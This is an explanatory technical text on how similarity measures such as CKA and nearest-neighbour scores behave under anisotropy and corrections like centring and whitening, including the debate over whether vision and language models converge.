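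Directions with little variance can also carry information. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on two datasets in turn and found that a linear probe could tell from the activations which dataset the model had seen more recently. The first ten principal components held less than 30% of the variance, and the datasets overlapped completely along the first two. The probe was using directions with little variance. Two models could differ greatly along such directions, and their CKA would hardly drop.

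## Whether different models converge: global and neighbour-based measures

Researchers use similarity measures to test whether separately trained models are coming to represent the world in the same way. CKA and a score based on nearest neighbours give different results, and both results depend on which inputs researchers choose and how many.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. By analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a model trained only on images and one trained only on text should come to represent the same things as similar.

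"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that different models should converge, partly because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. Larger models should also be better at finding the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves convergence for an idealised case in which models learn to distinguish observations that occur together from observations that do not. At the optimum, the inner product of two representations equals a constant plus the logarithm of the ratio of how often the two observations occur together to how often they would by chance. If pictures and text both recorded every event without loss, these ratios would be the same in both, and the models' inner products could differ only by a constant. A common offset in the representations can also add the same amount to every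 inner product, so two converged models could have very different raw cosines even in this ideal case.

Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, so the proof does not cover them. Huh and colleagues therefore gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models about which items were similar. The highest agreement score was about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

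They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They attribute this to CKA counting every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact similarity may not matter. They also tested a version that counts only pairs that are neighbours in both models. The trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

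### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

For each input $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first model, $A_i$, and in the second, $B_i$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{k}.$$

Here is a case with four items and $k=1$:

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Overlap |
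|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | tennis ball | orange | 0 |
| Orange | lemon | lemon | 1 |
| Tennis ball | lemon | racket | 0 |
| Racket | tennis ball | tennis ball | 1 |

The score is 2/4, or 0.5. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.33 here. With 1,024 items and $k=10$, as in the Wikipedia experiment, this average is about 0.01.

### What dominant directions do to neighbour lists

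The score uses only the order of the distances from each input, so any increasing transformation of those distances leaves it unchanged, even if the transformation differs between inputs. A model whose cosines all lie between 0.98 and 1 is therefore not at a disadvantage if it ran at sufficient numerical precision.

Neighbour-based measures still use cosine similarity or Euclidean distance to find neighbours, and a high-variance direction can dominate either. Suppose two models each represent 1,000 inputs with one large coordinate, which is 10 or −10, and a hundred small coordinates with variance 1. Inputs with opposite signs on the large coordinate are so far apart that an input's ten nearest neighbours all share its sign.

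| What the two models share | CKA | Neighbour score, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the large coordinate | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Only the hundred small ones | 0.01 | about 0.44 |

As in the earlier examples, CKA depends almost entirely on the large coordinate. The neighbour score depends on it much less. When the models share only the large coordinate, both draw their neighbours from the same 500 inputs, which barely raises the score above chance. When they share everything except the large coordinate, the score falls by more than half, because each model draws its neighbours from a different half of the inputs. A dominant direction that takes many values, such as one that follows text length, can create more false agreement, because inputs with nearly the same value may fill both neighbour lists.

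Huh and colleagues took some precautions against this. They capped activations above the 95th percentile because transformers produce outlier values. They did not report subtracting the mean, though, and they averaged each caption's vectors over its tokens, which can give all captions a similar large offset if the first token has a massive activation. (Using the last token instead gave no strong agreement.)

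*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models on captioned photographs. Centring the representations by subtracting each model's mean, then rescaling the vectors to length one, raised the neighbour score for every pair of models, by up to about 0.06. The gain is small on a scale from 0 to 1 but large relative to the peak score of 0.16. Anisotropy can therefore make models look less alike, as well as more alike.

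### Width, depth and permutation calibration

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues reanalysed the Wikipedia experiment and found two other sources of inflated scores, neither of which is anisotropy.

The first is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Greater width raises the chance level of CKA, and Murphy and colleagues had already shown that even random data can reach the maximum score. The widest models in the reanalysis had eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. The chance level of the neighbour score depends on $k$ and $n$ but not on width.

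The second is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every pair and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Suppose unrelated layers score 0.10 on average with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 pairs would score about 0.125 and the best of 4,000 about 0.136. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

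Since stronger language models tend to be wider and deeper, both effects could produce a trend that looks like convergence. Gröger and colleagues correct for them with a permutation test:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest score, $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner, using the same shuffle for all layers of the language model.
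3. Recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and record the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 200 times.
5. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with $s$. For a 5% significance level, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the lowest.
6. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0 if this is negative.

A raw score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1. Step 3 repeats the search over layers, so the threshold includes the chance increase in the highest score that comes from searching. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score would still favour deep models.

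The reanalysis covered 204 pairs of language and vision models. For each measure, Gröger and colleagues correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that the global trend largely disappears and the local one survives. A correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence of convergence. The raw correlation of 0.86 can be compatible with the "very weak trend" that Huh and colleagues saw with CKA, because a correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how steep.

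Gröger and colleagues also tried a form of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances, and found no agreement between models after calibration. Models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbours.

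Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern. Suppose a representation is a weighted sum of vectors for the input's attributes, such as "bridge" or "tourist attraction", plus noise. Inputs that share many attributes will then be close together in any good model. The weights can differ between models, so the exact distances can differ too.

They also question whether chance alone explains why wider models score higher. They argue that a wider model can store attributes in directions that overlap less, which makes its similarities more accurate. They found less overlap between attribute directions in wider models, though not between the raw representations. But any agreement gained this way would be genuine, so it should remain after calibration, and calibration removed most of the global trend.

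### What a shuffle leaves in place

Width and depth are different problems from anisotropy, whose effect on CKA would remain with unlimited inputs and a single pair of layers.

Calibration doesn't remove that effect, for the same reason that shuffling the prompts doesn't remove it in *Skin-Deep*. In the example with one large coordinate and a hundred small ones, two models that share only the large coordinate have a CKA of 0.99. Shuffling reduces CKA to nearly 0, so the threshold is also close to 0 and the calibrated score is still 0.99. This score shows that the models agree more than expected by chance, but not whether they agree on one direction or a hundred.

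Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a dataset has ten passages from each of a hundred books, passages from one book will resemble each other in any model, and shuffling them individually can set the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues note that such data need restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping.

### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (April 2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, asked what the neighbour score measures when there are only 1,024 items to choose from. In so small a set, a picture's nearest neighbour may have little in common with it, and two models can pick the same neighbour simply because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make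 of car.

They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for neighbours in deduplicated collections of up to 15 million pairs. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with $k=10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with $k=1$.

The task gets harder for any two models as the collection grows, so the study also compared models of the same kind. With $k=1$, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 across collections of up to a million items, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. The score alone therefore does not explain the drop between vision and language models. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the vision-language scores, but they still fell as the collection grew.

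When $k$ was kept at 1% of the collection's size, agreement stayed stable. A simple calculation reproduces both results. Suppose the items fall into fourteen equal categories, and the two models agree on the categories but are unrelated within them. With 1,024 items and $k=10$, the score would be about 0.14, close to the 0.135 that Koepke and colleagues measured. As the collection grew, the score would fall towards 0 if $k$ stayed at 10, but would stay near 0.14 if $k$ were 1% of the collection.

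Koepke and colleagues apply this point to the calibration study. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration could still be agreement on broad categories. In a collection of a million items, the relation between agreement and capability disappeared with $k=10$ and returned when $k$ was 1% of the items.

They also tested whether the original trend continued in 36 more recent open-weight language models. They fitted a line to the 19 models from the original study and used it to predict the agreement of the new ones. For four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted worse than the new models' average, because agreement had levelled off. For two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision models stayed the same throughout, so they may have limited how far agreement could rise.

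The neighbour score has a weakness too, because it can fall sharply when the overall arrangement has hardly changed. When Koepke and colleagues added more images for each caption, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The score fell because each image's neighbours were now mostly other images of the same caption, while each caption's neighbours belonged to different images.

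### Agreement in three directions

Koepke and colleagues then tested which principal components account for the agreement between a vision model and a language model. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 500-word descriptions and kept only the largest components of each model's representations. The rank correlation between the two models' pairwise cosine distances was 0.75 with three components and 0.55 with all of them, while CKA changed by only 0.01.

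The top three components held about 30% of the variance in each model but 80% of the weight in CKA. A high CKA between vision and language models therefore mostly reflects three shared directions. The remaining components hold structure that models of one kind share with each other but not with models of the other kind. Adding these components lowered the correlation between two vision models or two language models by at most 0.02, so they were not noise.

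It is less clear how far the disagreement is confined to fine detail. Koepke and colleagues used agreement between vision models as a ceiling for agreement between vision and language models. On distances within one ImageNet category, vision-language agreement reached 77–85% of that ceiling. On distances between category averages, it was 0.79, compared with at least 0.94 for pairs of vision models, so it reached at most 84% of the ceiling. By these ratios, vision and language models fall about as far short between categories as within them, which does not fit well with the conclusion that they share coarse structure but differ in fine detail.

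### Only dogs

Broad categories can dominate comparisons between vision models too. *The Re-Align Hackathon* (ICLR Workshop on Representational Alignment, 2026) describes a contest that year in which participants looked for 1,000 images on which vision models disagreed as much as possible, as measured by CKA. The winning entry stayed within one broad category, using only images of dogs and their wild relatives.

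*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* (2026) explains the strategy by writing the matrix of representations as $X=M+W$, where $M$ holds the average for each input's category and $W$ holds each input's deviation from that average. If the images show dogs, cars and furniture, the differences between category averages dominate the table of inner products. All competent image classifiers separate these categories, so the CKA between them is high. If every image belongs to the same category, the rows of $M$ are identical, so centring removes them and CKA depends only on $W$.

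The entrants started with 6,250 images of 118 dog breeds and seven wild species. Their final selection gave an average CKA of about 0.45 across roughly 141 models. The entry ranked 72nd, the lowest score they list, averaged about 0.61. The entrants also searched at length for the images on which 25 test models disagreed most, so the restriction to dogs does not account for all of this difference. They do not give the average CKA for a random selection of dogs, which would isolate the effect of the restriction. ImageNet classifiers also learn to tell the breeds apart, so dogs are not really a single category for these models.

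The same team also entered the opposite track, which asked for the 20 models that agreed most. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) reports that the most similar models under CKA had the lowest capacity. It suggests that small models have little room for anything beyond the categories that every classifier must learn. Among these models, high similarity was not a sign of high capability, contrary to what the Platonic hypothesis would suggest.

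### Is coarse agreement enough?

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that coarse agreement still counts. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, told Quanta Magazine in *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that scientists look for universals, and that models' similarities explain more than their differences. Nothing in the training of a text-only model forces it to group captions the way a vision model groups pictures, so even a match on broad categories needs an explanation.

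The score of 0.008 in the largest collection is also about 12,000 times the level expected by chance, which is less than one in a million with 15 million items and $k=10$. (Koepke and colleagues give a factor of about 800, which fits a collection of one million.) Two models would get this score if they agreed on groups of about 1,250 items and were unrelated within them. Such groups are much finer than fourteen categories. Koepke and colleagues argue, however, that truly shared representations would agree at every level of detail. They also found that most of the remaining matches in their large-collection examples were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, so the real agreement may be lower.

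Alexei Efros, a co-author of the scaling test, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions held very similar information by design, and that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Huh and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, suggesting that the information shared by two kinds of data limits how far models can align. They also found that more detailed captions increased agreement. In the later tests on ImageNet, agreement levelled off with descriptions of 100 to 250 words and stayed well below that between models of the same kind.

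*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models may be converging on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their data. This reading makes no claim about a single underlying reality. The paper also objects that similar internal structure is not enough to establish what a model represents. For example, two models could both have a dominant direction that separates indoor from outdoor photographs, but one direction might track brightness and the other furniture.

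## What each correction removes: centring, standardising, dropping components, whitening

Researchers can correct for dominant directions by changing the vectors before comparing them. With every correction, they assume that certain differences between representations do not matter. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the same point about the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. That hypothesis has several versions, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Two reasonable corrections can give different results for which inputs are most alike.

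### Four inputs under four treatments

Take a layer with two neurons and four inputs: A = (50, 13), B = (18, 10), C = (22, 5) and D = (30, 12). The mean is (30, 10), so centring gives (20, 3), (−12, 0), (−8, −5) and (0, 2). The first neuron has a variance of 152 and the second 9.5, and the correlation between them is 0.66. Standardising divides the centred values by 12.3 and 3.1, the two standard deviations. Whitening also removes the correlation. The cosines, with the highest in each column in bold, are:

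| Pair | Raw | Centred | Standardised | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.968 | −0.99 | −0.86 | −0.80 |
| A and C | **0.9995** | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.31 |
| A and D | 0.992 | 0.15 | **0.51** | −0.08 |
| B and C | 0.960 | **0.85** | 0.37 | −0.32 |
| B and D | 0.992 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.66** |
| C and D | 0.988 | −0.53 | −0.93 | −0.93 |

The most similar pair changes with each treatment. A and C have the highest raw cosine, nearly 1, because they lie in almost the same direction from the origin, but they are on opposite sides of the mean. B and C have the lowest raw cosine but the highest centred cosine, mainly because both are well below average on the high-variance neuron. After standardising, which puts the neurons on the same scale, A and D have the highest cosine.

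The whitened result is less intuitive. Whitening makes B and D similar because, in both, the second neuron is higher than expected from the first, given the correlation between the two neurons. B is low on the first neuron and average on the second, while D is average on the first and high on the second.

### Subtracting a mean

Global centring replaces each vector $x$ with $x-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean over a reference set of inputs. This removes the common offset but not the influence of high-variance directions. It does not change Euclidean distances, CKA or the difference between two vectors from the same layer.

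ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, shows how much an offset can hide. He averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then looked up which vocabulary entries each average pointed to most strongly. The top seven were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the fantasy list included "Elven" and "realms", and the science-fiction list included "interstellar" and "asteroids".

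The sports list still made little sense. ojorgensen attributes this to the average containing a component for sports, another for stories in general, and the offset. Subtracting the mean over stories of different genres, instead of the global mean, removed the general story component and the offset, and gave "scoreboard", "spectators" and "Wembley". This is one informal example, but it shows that the reference set determines what centring removes.

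Group-wise centring subtracts a separate mean for each group, such as each language:

$$x'_i=x_i-\mu_{g(i)},$$

where $g(i)$ is the group that input $i$ belongs to. It removes the offset and every difference between the group averages, leaving only variation within groups. Because different inputs shift by different amounts, this can change Euclidean distances and CKA as well as cosines. It is useful if the group differences are a nuisance. If the question is how a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, centring each group separately deletes the answer.

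Subtracting the mean also distorts similarities in small groups. With only two inputs, it always leaves opposite vectors, whose cosine is −1. Estimating the mean from other inputs of the same kind avoids this.

### Subtracting a random-pair baseline

The correction that Park, Yoon and colleagues use adjusts the scores instead of the vectors. If the mean random cosine is $\mu_c$, a cosine $s$ becomes

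$$s'=\frac{s-\mu_c}{1-\mu_c}.$$

This correction cannot change which pairs are most similar. In the four-input example the average raw cosine is 0.983, so A and C go from 0.9995 to 0.97 and remain the closest pair, even though they are nearly opposite after centring. B and C go from 0.960 to −1.39. The corrected score can fall below −1, so it is not a cosine.

RSA scores do not change, as with the baseline that Jeong tried. Neighbour scores do not change either. CKA computed from a table of cosines also stays the same, because its centring step removes the subtracted constant and its denominator cancels the scaling.

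### Standardising

Standardising works on one coordinate at a time:

$$x'_j=\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $j$. It removes the offset and gives every coordinate a variance of 1. This suits rogue dimensions, which are single coordinates, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that it usually brought cosines closer to human judgements.

Standardising doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, so a dominant direction spread over many coordinates can survive. If a layer has 768 coordinates and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, each coordinate has the same variance after standardising, but the direction in which they all rise together still holds about half of the total variance.

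The effect of standardising also depends on the axes. Rotating all the vectors first would change which coordinates have high variance, so standardising would then give different distances. Rotations don't change the results of RSA with Euclidean or cosine distance, but standardising before RSA makes the results depend on the individual neurons.

### Removing the top components

*All-but-the-Top* (2017), the method that Mu and Viswanath proposed for word vectors, subtracts the mean and then removes the $k$ largest principal components $u_1,\dots,u_k$:

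$$x'=(x-\mu)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(u_i\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,u_i .$$

*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that the leading components of word vectors mostly reflect frequency, so removing them should leave a cleaner measure of meaning.

*Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), which applies the method to language-model activations, prints $u_i\cdot x$ in the sum instead of $u_i\cdot(x-\mu)$. Taken literally, that formula adds the same term, $-\sum_i(u_i\cdot\mu)u_i$, to every vector. If the mean is large and points along one of the removed components, as it can when a rogue dimension has both a large mean and a large variance, the correction brings back a large offset. This would change cosines but not CKA or Euclidean distances.

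Researchers must choose how many components to remove, and the best number depends on the spectrum. With one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, removing one component eliminates the anisotropy, because the remaining variances are equal. If the eigenvalues instead fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/1,000, removing the top ten raises the participation ratio from 34 to 220, still far below the 990 that equal variances would give.

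The cutoff is also abrupt, since removing ten components deletes the tenth entirely and leaves the eleventh untouched, even if their variances are almost the same. Rudman and Eickhoff object that studies of component removal have mostly tested it on word similarity, which gives an incomplete picture of what the removed directions do. Parupudi found that removing ten components helped encoders with a dominant coordinate but slightly hurt the others.

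### Whitening

Whitening gives every direction the same variance. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, the transformation is

$$x'=W(x-\mu),\qquad W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}.$$

Many matrices $W$ satisfy this condition. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) uses ZCA whitening, which sets $W=D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^\top$, where $D$ contains the principal components and $\Lambda$ the eigenvalues of the covariance $\Sigma=D\Lambda D^\top$. This divides the coordinate along each principal component by its standard deviation and then rotates back to the original axes.

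The choice of whitening matrix $W$ does not affect cosines or Euclidean distances, because the inner product of two whitened vectors is $(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$, which contains $\Sigma^{-1}$ but not $W$ itself. Correlation distance can change with $W$ because it subtracts each vector's mean across coordinates, and that mean depends on the choice of axes.

Whitening removes the offset and all differences in variance between directions. It is reversible as long as no direction has zero variance, so the information in the original vectors is preserved. But every direction then counts equally in the comparison, even one that barely varied before whitening.

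Whitening is risky when the smallest variances are poorly estimated. Suppose 4,096 directions all have a true variance of 1, and a researcher estimates the covariance from 5,000 inputs. If the data are normally distributed, the smallest estimated variance will be about 0.009, according to random-matrix theory. Whitening would then stretch new vectors about tenfold along that direction, even though its true variance is the same as that of the others. With 100,000 inputs, the stretch would be only about 1.25 times.

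With fewer inputs than dimensions, some estimated variances are exactly zero and $\Sigma^{-1}$ does not exist. The usual solution is to add a ridge term, a small constant $\tau$ on the diagonal:

$$x'=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1/2}(x-\mu).$$

Regularised whitening adds a constant $\tau$ to each variance before rescaling, so a direction with variance $\lambda$ ends up with variance $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$. With $\tau=0.1$, variances of 100, 1 and 0.001 become 1.00, 0.91 and 0.01. This evens out the large variances and keeps the tiny ones small. If a larger sample is available, blending in its covariance matrix, as Rudman and Eickhoff do, estimates the covariance more accurately than adding a constant.

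Klabunde and colleagues describe another compromise, partial whitening, which has a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If a component's values across all inputs form a vector of norm $\sigma$, partial whitening rescales that vector to norm $\alpha\sigma+(1-\alpha)$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives centring alone, and $\alpha=0$ gives full whitening. Kornblith and colleagues show that a ridge term can similarly connect CCA, which ignores the variance of components, to CKA, which weights components by their variance.

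### Which measures each correction can change

| Correction | Cosine | RSA | CKA | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global centring | Changes | Changes only with cosine or correlation distance | No effect | Changes only with cosine neighbours |
| Group-wise centring | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Random-pair baseline | New values, same order | No effect | No effect | No effect |
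| Standardising | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Removing top components | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Whitening | Changes | Changes | Changes; becomes subspace overlap | Changes |
| Causal inner product | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

"Changes" means that the correction can alter the score but does not always do so. *Compression Hacking* (2025) applied component removal, whitening and a form of shrinkage to several language models, which left the relationships between models on its own compression metrics largely unchanged. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), by contrast, whitening changed which tests for bias in word vectors were statistically significant.

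The table omits CCA because CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps and shifts, so global centring, standardising and full-rank whitening cannot change it. Dropping components can change it because that step is not invertible.

### When whitening erases the comparison

After whitening, all the eigenvalues in the formula for CKA are equal. If the models have $p_1$ and $p_2$ independent dimensions, the formula reduces to

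$$\text{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_1p_2}}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\sum_{j=1}^{p_2}(u_i\cdot w_j)^2 ,$$

where $u_i$ and $w_j$ are the two models' components, written as lists of values over the $n$ inputs and scaled to length one. Each model's components span a subspace of all the possible patterns over those inputs. The score measures how much the two subspaces overlap, regardless of how strongly either model uses any direction within its own.

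Centred patterns over $n$ inputs lie in a space of only $n-1$ dimensions, so large subspaces have to overlap. Two unrelated models with $p$ dimensions each score $p/(n-1)$ on average. For 768 dimensions, that is 0.08 with 10,000 inputs, 0.77 with 1,000 and exactly 1 with 769. With 769 inputs, both subspaces fill the whole space. In general, any two models with at least $n-1$ independent dimensions look identical.

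Kornblith and colleagues proved a more general version. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are two models' representation matrices, each with as many independent dimensions as inputs. In the square case, multiplying $X$ by the invertible matrix $X^{-1}Y$ gives $Y$. Any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps must give $X$ and $Y$ the same similarity to any third representation.

RSA and neighbour scores fail in the same situation. If a model's representations of $n$ inputs vary along $n-1$ independent dimensions, whitening with the covariance of those inputs places them all at equal distances, with a cosine of $-1/(n-1)$ for every pair. An RDM with identical entries can't be correlated with another RDM, and every input's neighbours are tied. Jeong's 21 emotion vectors would lose all their structure this way, because they come from layers with many more than 21 neurons.

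Estimating the covariance from a separate, much larger sample avoids this exact collapse, but ordinary CKA then needs debiasing. Whitening raises the participation ratio to the number of dimensions, and the chance level of CKA rises with it. A large increase in CKA after whitening may therefore be an artefact, unless the researcher uses debiased CKA.

### The causal inner product

Ordinary whitening uses the covariance of the activations, but Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed an inner product based on the output vocabulary. A language model scores each next token $y$ by the dot product $\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation vector for the text so far and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's stored vector, called its unembedding. As in the recommender models that Steck and colleagues studied,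 stretching one set of vectors and shrinking the other to match leaves every score unchanged, so the predictions do not determine which angles are right.

Their solution is to look for an inner product in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. For example, a word's language can change without its grammatical gender changing. The version that researchers use in practice is

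$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the unembeddings by multiplying them by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$.

When the unembeddings are whitened, the activations must be multiplied by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}$ to keep $\lambda\cdot\gamma$ the same, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) does. If the unembeddings have a variance of 9 along some direction, the causal inner product divides their components there by 3 and multiplies the activations' components by 3. Dominant directions in the activations therefore shrink only if the unembeddings vary little along them. The common offset remains unless the researcher subtracts it separately.

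Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, used this inner product to compare 28 differences between languages, such as English to French, in three models. Most pairs that did not share a language were nearly at right angles. But they warn that whitening in a space with many dimensions can produce this result by itself. In Qwen3-4B, whose vectors have 2,560 entries, the cosine between two random whitened vectors typically differs from zero by only about 0.02. Their better evidence is that the exceptions tended to involve related languages.

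*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this criticism more broadly, arguing that the right angles Park's group reported occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. Comparing real data with shuffled data helps distinguish meaningful right angles from these. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) tested whether, in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the step from a broad category to a narrower one is at right angles to the broad category's vector. The angles were close to 90 degrees for the real categories, but clearly different when parent categories were randomly reassigned. A simple model of which words occur together predicted the same pattern. The geometry may therefore be real in this case, and it does not need whitening to appear, since the conclusions were similar with and without it.

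### Do concepts avoid the dominant directions?

Removing or shrinking dominant directions makes most sense if they contain little information about the concepts a researcher wants to compare. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as verb forms and translations, in 17 base language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They computed each concept's direction as the average difference between the final-layer activations for the two words in each pair, then measured how much of that direction lay along the high- and low-variance directions of the unembeddings.

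In all 17 models, the concept directions lay mostly in low-variance directions, but by this measure random directions do too. If one direction out of ten holds half of the variance, a random vector has on average only a tenth of its squared length there, so it appears to lie away from the dominant direction. On the study's scale, where negative values indicate alignment with low-variance directions, the concepts averaged −0.28, only 0.08 below comparable random directions. The concepts scored lower than the random directions in 13 of the 17 models, all except two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

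Acharya and colleagues say two other methods of finding concept directions confirm their result, but at least one of them adds little evidence. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions in that model.

This result also doesn't show whether activations should be corrected, because its variances come from the unembedding matrix. A direction in which the unembedding vectors vary little could still have high variance in the activations, so concepts may lie along the directions that dominate cosine similarity or CKA.

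Concept directions built from the unembeddings, by contrast, leaned towards high-variance directions in four models, averaging about +0.07, compared with −0.10 for random pairs of tokens. This reversal fits the causal inner product, in which multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives its activation direction and so shifts it towards low-variance directions.

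A separate test in the same study was less favourable to that theory. It used a rotation to align concept vectors across languages, with and without whitening by the unembedding covariance, for four language pairs in each of the 17 models. Whitening did better than the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, with an average gain of 0.0009. A control that kept the real eigenvalues but used random eigenvectors did better than the plain rotation in 51.0%, with an average gain of 0.0010.

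Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from damping large directions in general, not the specific directions determined by the model's vocabulary. However, the win rates were so close to chance that there was hardly any benefit to explain. Their formula also multiplies the source vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which is correct for unembeddings, but if the vectors came from activations, Park, Choe and Veitch's theory would require $\Sigma^{1/2}$. The test is good evidence against this whitening formula but weaker evidence against the causal inner product.

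The high-variance directions also contained information. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to identify parts of speech in English, using activations projected onto either the top or the bottom 10% of the unembedding directions. The top 10% did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy was 62.8% with the top directions and 57.6% with the bottom ones. The bottom 10% did better in two Qwen2.5 models, and in both models tested on Chinese. Both groups clearly contain grammatical information, so these results only weakly support the idea that high-variance directions specialise in syntax.

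Steering gave somewhat stronger evidence that the two groups have different roles. The researchers split each concept vector into its top and bottom parts and added one or the other to the activations. In four of five models, adding the top part disrupted the prediction of ordinary text more than adding the bottom part did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top part raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 383%, compared with 223% for the bottom part. They counted only 13 of their 30 settings because they excluded any where either part made the model collapse, a rule they chose after seeing the results.

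Whether a dominant direction is noise therefore depends on the model and the question. When comparing meanings, we can safely ignore the punctuation and position signals that Timkey and van Schijndel found, but when comparing fine-tuned classifiers, we should keep the task answers that Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff found in the largest coordinates.

### Does anisotropy harm a model?

Much of the early literature treated anisotropy as a defect in the model as well as an obstacle to measuring similarity, on the grounds that vectors crowded into a narrow cone have less room to represent differences in meaning. Several studies supported this view by showing that centring or removing components improved scores on similarity tasks. Rudman and Eickhoff reply that centring does not change isotropy when it is defined by the covariance matrix, so the benefits of centring are not evidence that isotropy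 helps.

One study directly tested how isotropy affects performance by adding a penalty to fine-tuning that could make representations either more or less isotropic. It covered three related language models, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks, with five random seeds each. Making the representations more isotropic tended to lower performance, and the best setting always made them less isotropic. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, that setting scored higher in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, lower in five, and the same in one.

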